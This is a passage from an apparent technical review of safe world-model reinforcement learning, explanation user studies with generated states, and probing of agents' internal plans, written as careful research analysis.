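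Another version does not plan when it acts. Its policy learns from imagined rollouts, as in DreamerV3, but uses the combined score. A third version plans and also uses the multiplier with the cost critic to account for dangers more than 15 steps away.

Huang and colleagues tested these agents in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which small robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Some tasks include vases, and touching or moving one incurs a cost. On five tasks with camera input, the version without planning earned similar rewards to LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model and a cost limit, and incurred 94.3% less cost. The planning version earned more than the version without planning on a task with moving obstacles. It did worse on a task where the best strategy was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in a box, a strategy it rarely found by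 sampling short action sequences.

Further tests compared the version without planning with ordinary DreamerV3 in two racing games:

| Game | Harm to avoid | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost | DreamerV3: return | DreamerV3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | Skidding wheels | 763.1 | 0.04 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | Barriers and fences | 25.3 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 56.4 |

In Car Racing, the agent avoided almost all skidding for less than 2% of its return. In FormulaOne, safety cost it about a fifth.

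For the camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 rather than zero. Their cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states, so with a limit of zero the planner might have rejected every plan. They also found that costs did not fall unless they trained the world model to reconstruct images. This training seems to help the model keep track of hazards.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same design to robots that follow natural-language instructions. A video model generates the rollouts, and the policy trains on separate estimates of reward and cost, which a multiplier combines.

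### Switching to a safer policy

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies rather than a single policy that balances reward against cost and has to compromise everywhere. The first pursues reward, and the second learns to keep predicted costs low while imitating the first as closely as it can, so that it still makes progress on the task.

Before each action, the agent imagines what would happen if the reward-seeking policy stayed in control for a fixed number of steps, and adds up the predicted costs. If the total exceeds the budget, the safety-seeking policy chooses the next action. Otherwise the reward-seeking policy does.

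Oseni and colleagues tested this on one Safety-Gymnasium task with two kinds of robot. The robot earns rewards for moving in a circle, and each step outside a boundary counts as one violation. Nightmare Dreamer had a million steps of experience, while the agents it was compared with had 10 million but no world model. Nightmare Dreamer's violations stayed near zero, within the allowed limit, and it reached its best reward sooner. The comparison shows that a world model lets an agent learn from less experience, but not that switching works better than SafeDreamer's approach, because the experiment didn't include other agents with world models.

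Another flaw in the switching rule is that it checks whether the reward-seeking policy will lead to danger, but not whether the other policy could still prevent it. For example, if a car needs 20 steps to stop and the rollout covers only 15, the rule will detect a crash too late for the car to stop.

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent imagines taking its proposed action and then following a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. If the estimated chance of a violation is too high, the backup policy acts instead. The method also handles rules about sequences of events. In one test on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

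They compared several agents built on DreamerV3 in PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task where a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards:

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without costs | 22.2 | 0.0562 |
| DreamerV3 with a multiplier | 19.1 | 0.0111 |
| AMBS, an earlier method that overrides risky actions | 16.7 | 0.0038 |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.0050 |

No method eliminated violations. The multiplier reduced them by 80% but also reduced the return by 14%. Overriding individual actions reduced violations by more than 90% and the return by more than 20%.

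Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) look for latent states from which the robot will fail whatever it does, such as those in which a bag is bound to spill. Their safety value is the robot's safety margin at the worst moment of the imagined future, assuming it does its best to stay safe from now on. Harmless moments elsewhere in that future don't improve this value, as they would an average cost.

### Discarding rollouts the model is unsure about

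All these agents depend on a world model that may be wrong. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, try to detect when it is. Alongside DreamerV3's world model, they train five small networks to predict the encoder's next output from the current latent state and action. The uncertainty is the variance of the five predictions:

u = ¼ × (sum of the squared distances between each prediction and their average)

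The agent uses this measure of uncertainty in two ways. It adds a bonus to the reward for uncertain states, so the policy visits places where the model still has something to learn. It also excludes a rollout from the policy's training if at least a quarter of its states are risky. A state counts as risky if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the usual level for that step of a rollout. The threshold is set for each step because uncertainty normally grows as a rollout gets longer.

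After 100,000 training steps, the agent drove 502 metres on a highway in the driving simulator CARLA and earned a reward of 476, compared with 391 metres and 375 for DreamerV3. Each of the two uses of uncertainty, on its own, also improved on DreamerV3. But the agent's measured crash intensity was higher too, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. The longer distance may explain this, since intensity per metre was almost the same (6.1 compared with 6.3). Better imagination improved the car's driving without making it noticeably safer, and the method didn't penalise crashes separately from the reward. The bonus would also be risky on a real road, because it encourages the car to try situations its model can't yet predict.

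### When all the predictions are wrong together

Like Dream-MPC's uncertainty penalty, this method misses errors that all the networks share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A set of networks trained on the same drives disagreed no more inside this area than outside it. They were all wrong in the same way, and a car that relied on their disagreement as a warning hit an obstacle.

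Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image:

error = distance between the predicted and the observed latent state

The safety filter sets a radius based on the model's recent prediction errors, with larger errors giving a larger radius. It then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the most dangerous one. If that state is too dangerous, a safety policy takes over. In the slippery area, the radius grew quickly and the car steered away in time.

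In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained a decoder and used it to draw the worst state the filter found, which in their example shows the vase toppling. A viewer can learn more from this picture than from an ordinary rollout, because it shows the state that made the filter intervene. But it isn't a forecast of what will probably happen, and some of the latent states the filter considers may not correspond to anything physically possible.

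Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Across 480 runs, they replayed recordings of successful and failed movements and checked whether each of four filters changed the result. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued only half as many failing throws as theirs. When the arm jerked suddenly, a filter based on disagreement also rescued many throws, so disagreement can work when an action is clearly unusual. Cao and Bansal note that their filter is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It becomes more cautious only after the model makes a visible error, which may be too late if the first error causes an accident.

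### When the camera is wrong

A mismatch between prediction and observation can also mean that a sensor has failed. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use it to decide which sensors to ignore. Their surprise measure is the divergence between the encoder's z, which uses the new sensor data, and the dynamics predictor's guess, which doesn't:

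surprise = KL(z given h and the sensor data ‖ z given h alone)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent computes the surprise for each sensor separately, switches sensors off in order, starting with the most surprising, and uses the combination with the lowest surprise. It trains with randomly missing sensors so that a missing input isn't itself surprising.

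An agent with only one camera can't switch to another. It reconstructs the image and checks whether the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. If so, it tries to clean up the image, and if that fails, it ignores the image and acts on the world model's prediction.

In the preprint *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their agent in Safety Gymnasium by corrupting one of three camera views with noise, glare, jitter or blocked areas. The agent kept the highest scores overall and did well on the ratio of score to cost. In three CARLA driving tasks with up to five failed sensors, ordinary DreamerV3's scores often fell to near or below zero, while their agent's scores usually declined only slightly.

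The preprint also compares surprise with a classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognise one kind of noise. When three-quarters of the images were corrupted with that noise, the classifier led to a better driving score than surprise did, 572 compared with 242. With glare, which the classifier hadn't been trained on, the score was −578, compared with 100 for surprise. The scores varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that surprise is more useful for faults that nobody anticipated.

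Real dangers can also be surprising. If a child runs into the road, an agent that rejects the image would keep driving as if the road were empty, as it had imagined. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't know which parts of an observation are noise. Their tests with several sensors always left at least one sensor intact, and they mainly studied corrupted images rather than unfamiliar events.

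Cao and Bansal use a very similar mismatch but conclude that the model is wrong, which is the right conclusion on slippery ground. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead blame the camera, which is right in glare. The mismatch alone can't show whether the model or the camera is wrong, but becoming more cautious makes sense in either case. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over when it rejects its input.

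### What a low average cost can hide

Huang and colleagues calculated SafeDreamer's final costs from 10 episodes at a time. If an accident happens in one episode out of 20, any given set of 10 has a 60% chance of not including one. An average also doesn't show how severe the accidents are. Over 100 episodes, the average cost of 0.43 in FormulaOne could come from brief contacts in 43 episodes or from a single crash that lasts 43 steps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that limiting the expected cost doesn't make any particular trajectory safe, and that estimation errors can cause even the average to exceed the limit.

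RECREG aims for a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability that a violation ever occurs. If the risks allowed at each step add up to at most 5%, the agent starts in a safe enough state, and every check is correct, the total risk is at most 5%. Over 100 steps, that allows a risk of 0.05% per step. For environments with a finite number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that checks with a learned model are reliable if the model's error δ is no larger than the allowed risk divided by the number of steps it looks ahead. With a risk of 0.05% and ten steps of lookahead, δ must be at most 1 in 20,000 for every state and action. The version built on DreamerV3 has a guarantee only if its model is accurate enough, and nobody can confirm that for every state a camera might show.

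Apart from the tomato experiment, all these results come from simulators, which can detect every contact and assign it a penalty. A household robot would need some other way to detect that it had broken something. Its designers would also still face the problem of listing every possible harm in advance.

### Learning about danger without causing it

A cost predictor needs examples of harm, so an agent that learns while acting has to cause some harm. SafeDreamer's first recordings come from random actions. Huang and colleagues plot the average cost per step during training but don't report the total number of violations. Oseni and colleagues don't report that total either, so Nightmare Dreamer's near-zero final cost doesn't show how often the robot crossed the boundary while learning.

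Kazantzidis and colleagues report that in Car Racing, an agent that learned by driving in the actual game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. Agents trained entirely inside the world model spent none there during training. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the first agent was trying to maximise its score rather than stay off the grass, and the count of zero doesn't include the driving recorded to train the world model.

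Cao and Bansal deliberately collected failures. Their data included 1,286 failures in 3,000 simulated attempts by the arm with the vase, and 150 failures in 500 attempts by the real arm. Dropping a tomato on the floor is harmless, but few people would let a robot break 150 vases, let alone injure someone, to teach it what to avoid.

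## Studies in which people are shown generated states to understand an agent

The agents in those experiments learned what to avoid from a cost that someone had defined. People who have to approve a finished agent also need to find the situations it handles badly, including ones nobody thought to define, and generated states might help them. In the studies below, people look at pictures and then answer questions about how the agent behaves. Unlike the people who labelled clips for ReQueST, they don't train the agent.

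### Searching for states that an agent misjudges

In an early study, *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) searched for images that would make trained agents produce particular outputs. For example, they looked for states in which even the agent's best action has a low Q-value, meaning that the predicted outcome is poor whatever the agent does, and states in which one action has a much higher Q-value than another. They also suggested looking for states in which the agent is very uncertain what to do.

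The search runs over the latent code x of an image generator and looks for the lowest value of

T(Q-values for the generated image) + α × R(x)

R measures how far x is from the codes the generator normally uses, and α sets how much that matters. For states with no good way out, T is

T = Σ qᵢ·e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

T is an average of the Q-values that gives the most weight to the highest. If the Q-values are 1, 2 and 5 and β is 1, T is about 4.8. The search can therefore lower T only by finding a state in which even the best action is bad.

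Rupprecht and his co-authors found that without a generator, changing individual pixels produces images that look like noise to a person but still cause extreme outputs from the agent. Standard remedies such as blurring didn't help. A generator trained on 10,000 frames of the agent's play keeps the search close to images that could come from the game.

An ordinary generator tends to leave out small objects, such as the ball in the tennis-like game Pong. The researchers therefore gave more weight to pixels that strongly affect the agent's output, and penalised the generator if the agent responded differently to a redrawn frame than to the original. To test the generator, they let agents play while seeing only redrawn frames. The Pong agent scored 14 with real frames, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. But in Q\*bert, another Atari game, the score fell from 64 to 31, so those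 images still lacked something the agent needed.

The researchers found a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When they searched for states in which the agent valued a given action highly, low-oxygen states appeared for every action, although going up was the only sensible action in those states. They then watched the agent play and saw that it died mostly from suffocation rather than from collisions.

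They also trained an agent to drive a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. Of 16 generated states in which the agent expected a low return, several showed other cars or red lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they moved the agent to a simulation with pedestrians looking at their phones, it ran people over.

In both cases, the pictures suggested a fault and running the agent confirmed it. This shows that the method can lead a tester to a real problem. It doesn't show how often that would happen, or whether other people would interpret the pictures correctly. The study had no participants, and the researchers had designed the driving test to contain this flaw. The generator could also explain the missing pedestrians. If it had seen only careful pedestrians, it might have been unable to draw a near-collision, however dangerous the agent considered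 one.

### Generating the state the agent would have needed

Singh and colleagues start from a more specific question: why did the agent do this when the user wanted it to do that? Their method adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3 and works as follows:

1. The user names the action they wanted.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state this action would lead to.
3. The reverse world model takes that state and the action, and generates the state that would have come before.
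4. The decoder draws this earlier state, so the user can compare it with the actual one.

For example, if a robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour, the image might show the pallet in the colour the robot needed to see.

The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the ordinary one, but in reverse order and without the rewards. It therefore learns which states tended to come before a given action and result. Because the recordings also include actions from earlier in training, these states may differ from the ones that would make the finished policy choose that action. The method doesn't feed the generated state back to the policy to check whether it chooses that action. It also has no mathematical identity like the one that relates a belief map to an agent's values.

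Singh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 people to test whether the images help. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that common sense would be of little use. A control group of 33 saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The other 37 also saw a generated image next to each snapshot.

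Participants then had to say what someone had changed in the environment. They picked one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with images | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% | 11.9 |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% | 12.8 |
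| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% | 7.0 |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% | 5.1 |

This is a large effect. The overall test treats each person's four answers as independent, which overstates its precision, but the difference was also statistically significant in each scenario.

The non-essential object is the most interesting case for safety because the agent had learned to depend on something the recipe didn't require, which a tester would have little reason to check for. Nearly three-quarters of the people who saw the images still missed this dependence.

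People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction (p = 0.004), more trust (p = 0.034) and lower mental workload (p = 0.0001). Both they and the control group took roughly three and a half minutes per scenario.

### What the coffee trial compared

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents. Each agent trained in an environment where nothing was ever moved, blocked or removed, so that a small change would make it fail. They needed failures they could control, but overfitting also made the explanations unusually easy to produce. The reverse model had seen only one layout, so its images would tend to show that layout, and participants could look for what had changed. A robot trained in many kitchens might have dozens of earlier states that fit the user's preferred action, and one image would show only one of them.

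The control group got no alternative explanation, such as a screenshot of the original environment, so the trial shows only that the generated images were better than no explanation. A screenshot might have helped people just as much, without a reverse world model.

The explanation could also give away the answer to the test question. People were asked which object had changed, and the images could show the missing object. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that explanations of what would have changed an agent's action often contain the answer to the test. A harder test would ask people to predict what the agent will do in an environment they haven't seen.

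### Altered frames that reveal what an agent ignores

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) included a rival explanation. The study's 60 participants watched two agents that played the shooting game Space Invaders about equally well. One agent couldn't see its own ship, and participants had to work out which agent had the fault.

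Participants then saw frames from the game, each next to a second frame with the differences highlighted. The second frame was meant to show a small change that would make the agent act differently. For half the participants, a generative network produced this frame. For the other half, it was the closest match among 25 million real frames in which the agent had chosen another action.

With generated frames, the share of people who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% could describe the fault. With real frames, the share fell from 63% to 47%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant, and only 17% could describe the fault. The real frames often differed from the originals in irrelevant ways, such as extra aliens. The ship never moved in the generated frames for the faulty agent, which was a useful clue.

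In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) later fed such altered frames back to the Space Invaders agents to check whether the agents would take the intended action. With frames made by the earlier method, they did so only 17–18% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with six actions. So these frames can help people see what an agent ignores, but they mostly fail to show what would change its action.

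Huber and colleagues' own generator succeeded in 46–70% of cases, depending on the agent. They tested it with agents that played Pacman for different rewards. Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each of three agents, for a maximum of three points. The average score was 0.80 without altered frames, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The study was registered in advance, but excluding people who never looked at the altered frames or answered carelessly left 23 of 30 people in the new method's group and all 30 in the control group. This may have favoured the new method.

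Participants also had to choose which agent should play for them if they wanted to survive longer or score more points. The altered frames made no difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well to judge which strategy suits a goal.

The method in *RACCER* (2023) finds states by searching through actions in the environment instead of generating new ones, so the agent can reach every state shown. In a study using a small grid game, 121 people saw states from either RACCER or GANterfactual-RL. Those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's actions slightly more accurately (76.2% compared with 70.9%), but were no better at choosing the right agent for a goal (53.2% compared with 58.6%, with 50% expected from guessing).

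### Showing people alternative futures

Other groups have shown people short videos of what an agent would do next. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), a simulated car drives along a highway while a marker shows where its second-best action would have led. Participants judged which of two things the agent prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes.

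Among 115 people, those who saw these videos were right 42% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw only clips of the car's actual driving. Those who also saw a chart of how much each kind of reward contributed to the decision were right 64% of the time. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, because guessing between two options should give 50%, yet the paper describes 42% as better than random. In a second study of 49 people, participants again answered best with the videos and chart together, but 28 ranked the videos alone as their favourite explanation and 26 ranked the combination last.

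In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether videos help people predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten videos and then had to pick the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three options.

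People who had seen only ordinary runs from the familiar room were right 4% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Frost and colleagues had noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. Videos from more varied starting points raised the score to 36%, about the same as guessing. They also didn't significantly help people predict whether the agent would succeed. Each group in the first task had only ten people, but the videos came from the actual simulator, so errors in a learned world model can't explain the poor results.

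In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53% of the time when shown a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, 35% with a forecast of future rewards, 29% with a description of the next action, and 23% with a map of the pixels that influenced the action.

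One of the agents was trying to lose a life as fast as possible. Even with the video, fewer than half of the answers about this agent were right, and many people thought it was trying to survive or hunt ghosts. People were generally overconfident, and how well they felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

The studies used different tasks and comparisons, so their effect sizes can't be ranked exactly:

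| Study | Task | With the pictures or videos | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Say what had changed | 65% | 27% without images |
| Olson and colleagues | Find the faulty agent | 90% | 57% before seeing the frames |
| Huber and colleagues | Name the objects that matter | 1.65 out of 3 | 0.80 without altered frames |
| Towers and colleagues | Identify the goal | 53% | 25% by guessing |
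| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* | Judge the agent's priorities | 42% | 31% with ordinary clips |
| Frost and colleagues | Recognise behaviour in a new room | 36% | 33% by guessing |
| *RACCER* | Choose an agent for a goal | 53% | 59% with the other method |

The gains are largest when people can see the answer almost directly in the picture, as with a missing object or a ship that never moves. They are small or absent when people have to predict behaviour somewhere new or choose which agent to use, which is closer to what someone has to do before approving a robot. The studies also use very simple settings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

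### Causal chains as an alternative to pictures

Someone shown a picture has to work out which details matter. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead use a world model made of named variables, with statistical tests to find which variables affect which. To explain an action, they simulate the most likely future and trace the links from the action to the reward. In a task from the strategy game StarCraft II, these links explain why the agent builds a supply depot. It needs the depot to build barracks, which produce marines, and each marine earns a reward.

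The StarCraft agent learned its policy inside this model, so the explanation is closely connected to how it learned to choose. But the researchers first had to reduce the game's hundreds of variables to six. The model also didn't capture that more workers bring in more money, because the agent had rarely tried building more of them. The experiments tested the model's accuracy and its use in training, but didn't measure whether the chains help people.

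### Whether higher trust is a good result

Singh and colleagues count the rise in trust as a success, but their participants had just watched four agents fail. One survey item was "I am wary of the tool", and participants could have taken "the tool" to mean either the error reports or the coffee-making agent. More trust in the reports would have been reasonable, because the ones with images did help participants, but more trust in the agent would have been a mistake, because the images didn't make it any more reliable.

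*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that explanations should make people's trust match what a robot can do, which sometimes means lowering it. Too much trust is probably more dangerous for oversight than too little, because a supervisor who overestimates a robot may approve its plans without checking them. The robot could then break a vase even though a generated image had accurately shown the broken vase beforehand.

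Explanations may raise trust regardless of their content. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people received visual, rule-based or verbal explanations of an optimisation program. Trust rose with all three formats, with no statistically significant differences between them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. It also describes a study of brain scans in which fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. None of these studies used generated states, but a realistic picture could plausibly have the same effect.

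Higher trust can also be justified. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to train an agent and then chose whether to let it play for them. The group whose display led to the most delegation also ended up with the best agents. It was the only group in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than those who didn't.

A system can also choose when to show an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that supporting explanations improved people's decisions when shown only at moments of low trust. Showing them all the time was less useful, and in some tasks people seemed to rely on them too much when their trust was already adequate.

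The coffee trial could test directly for over-trust if participants saw both working and failing agents and said which ones they would leave unsupervised. Images that help oversight should make people more willing to rely on the working agents and less willing to rely on the failing ones. If the images raised trust in both equally, they would make a supervisor more likely to miss a failure.

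## Measurements inside networks: does the picture match what the agent uses?

The participants in the coffee trial could not check whether the generated images matched anything the agent had computed. To find out, researchers have to examine the network itself. They mainly use probes, which read information out of the network, and interventions, which change that information to see what depends on it.

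### Probes and interventions

To build a linear probe, researchers freeze a trained network and run it on thousands of images. They record the numbers inside it (h₁, h₂ and so on) along with a fact they already know, such as the position of a ball. Then they look for the weights that best predict the fact:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The usual score on new images is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

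A probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a robot's latent state has one number for the box and one for the vase, and the robot scores a plan as 8 × box + 0 × vase. A probe can read the vase's number perfectly, but the plan's score doesn't depend on it.

A causal intervention tests for this dependence by changing a number inside the network while the camera image stays the same. Setting the vase's number to 0 leaves the score at 8, whereas setting the box's number to 0 lowers the score to 0. Real networks spread information over many numbers, so researchers usually shift all of them at once along the probe's weights:

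new h = h + α × w

where α sets the size of the shift.

### What two Atari world models represent

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both methods to world models that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One model, IRIS, turns each frame into 16 symbols called tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The other, DIAMOND, generates frames by diffusion. The probes used 10,000 frames per game, and the true values came from the game's memory. In Breakout, the best layer of each model gave these R² scores:

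| Variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels, with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Game score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score reveal little about the models, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The results for the ball are more informative, because a linear probe can't find it in the pixels. Using small neural networks as probes raised the result for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 for both models but barely improved the result for its vertical position. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes located the ball with an R² of at least 0.95.

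The probes measured where the ball is now, not where it will be. IRIS's image encoder alone gave a score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions added only 0.02.

Zhang then shifted the activations in a middle layer of IRIS in the direction of the probes' weights. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Shifts for the paddle changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

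The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. A large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb a network. Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random shifts, or test whether an agent would act differently.

### Whether an edited state leads to the right future

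Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their model predicts how two discs move and collide. They edited its hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one disc, and let the model run for 12 steps without further help. The predictions had to match a simulator's output for the new velocity and be better than those produced by random edits and by edits meant for a different change.

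Edits along four directions in a hidden state of 192 numbers were enough. The method met a standard set in advance, which required success in two of three newly trained networks. But edits to a disc's position failed the comparison with the controls. The model's training data also included examples of altered velocities, so a model trained only on ordinary recordings might do worse.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, obtained a less encouraging result with TD-MPC2, the planning agent without a decoder, on a task where a pendulum has to swing upright. They edited the latent state and compared the model's response with a simulator's:

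relative error = size of (model's response − true response) / size of true response

A model that ignored the edit would have an error of 1. Across seven versions of the agent, the average error was 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, 1.29 to 1.61 after ten, and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25, so ignoring the edit would have been more accurate at ten and 25 steps. Without edits, six of the seven versions predicted the pendulum's path over ten steps significantly better than a method that looked up similar moments in old recordings.

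These edits used pendulum speeds outside the training data, and a simple linear map translated the latent states back into observations, so the test itself may have caused some of the error. Still, an accurate rollout along a familiar path is poor evidence that the model would respond correctly if something in the scene were different.

An agent can also choose well when its rollouts are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 solved simple control tasks even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. To see what compensated for the errors, they removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. The reward dropped sharply in two of three tasks with camera input. The agent's good choices had therefore relied heavily on those networks, and a video decoded from its rollouts wouldn't show what they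 contributed.

Probes can miss this problem. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a perfect model's predictions of how a cart and pole would move. The reward fell, but probes could still read the state perfectly, because the noise affected the transitions and not the encoding of each state.

### A Sokoban agent that plans without a world model

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no separate world model and never learned to generate future states. It plays Sokoban, a game in which it must push four boxes onto four targets. Its network has three layers, and each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a tick.

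Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent might plan square by square. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will a box next be pushed off this square, if one ever is?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what happens later in the game, so an accurate probe is decoding a forecast from the network. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for its own square, so it had 160 weights. Training used 3,000 games, and testing used another 1,000.

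These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the first probes, so the network seems to store the forecast for each square at that square's place in its memory.

The answers, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the agent replaced this plan with a longer route that kept the corridor open.

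Researchers measured this refinement by making the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do. Extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

### Changing the plan changes the route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random weights of similar size for comparison:

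| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only part of the long route. The network computed the rest, and the arrows read from its memory changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, although the levels were specially built and random weights sometimes worked too.

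Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where a similar network stores its plans. The network has 96 memory channels, each with one number per square. In many of them, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

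They also found weights that extend a path by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Such a change would be hard to find without understanding how the plan works, but 21 of the 96 channels remained unexplained.

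An agent can therefore have internal futures that no decoder displays. Someone who looked only for a world model would conclude that the Sokoban agent has no plan to inspect. Even in an agent with a world model, the decoder could miss plans formed by the policy network, because it shows only the world model's states.

Finding such plans also requires a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues could define a plan as directions on a grid, but nobody has an equally obvious definition for a household robot. Bush and colleagues report early signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

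### What a decoder can add or leave out

Many decoders learn by reducing the average squared difference between their output and the real image. If the latent state omits the vase, as in the earlier example, but 90% of the training images with that state show one, the decoder minimizes its error by drawing the average of all the training images with that state, in which the vase is slightly faded. A diffusion decoder would instead draw one of the possibilities, so about 90% of its pictures would show a sharp vase.

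The decoder that Guei and colleagues added to MuZero failed to draw the ball in Breakout, possibly because leaving out a small object adds little to the error. They also varied how much weight training gave to the decoder. Low weights produced mostly incorrect pictures and higher weights produced much better ones, but the agent's average score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend.

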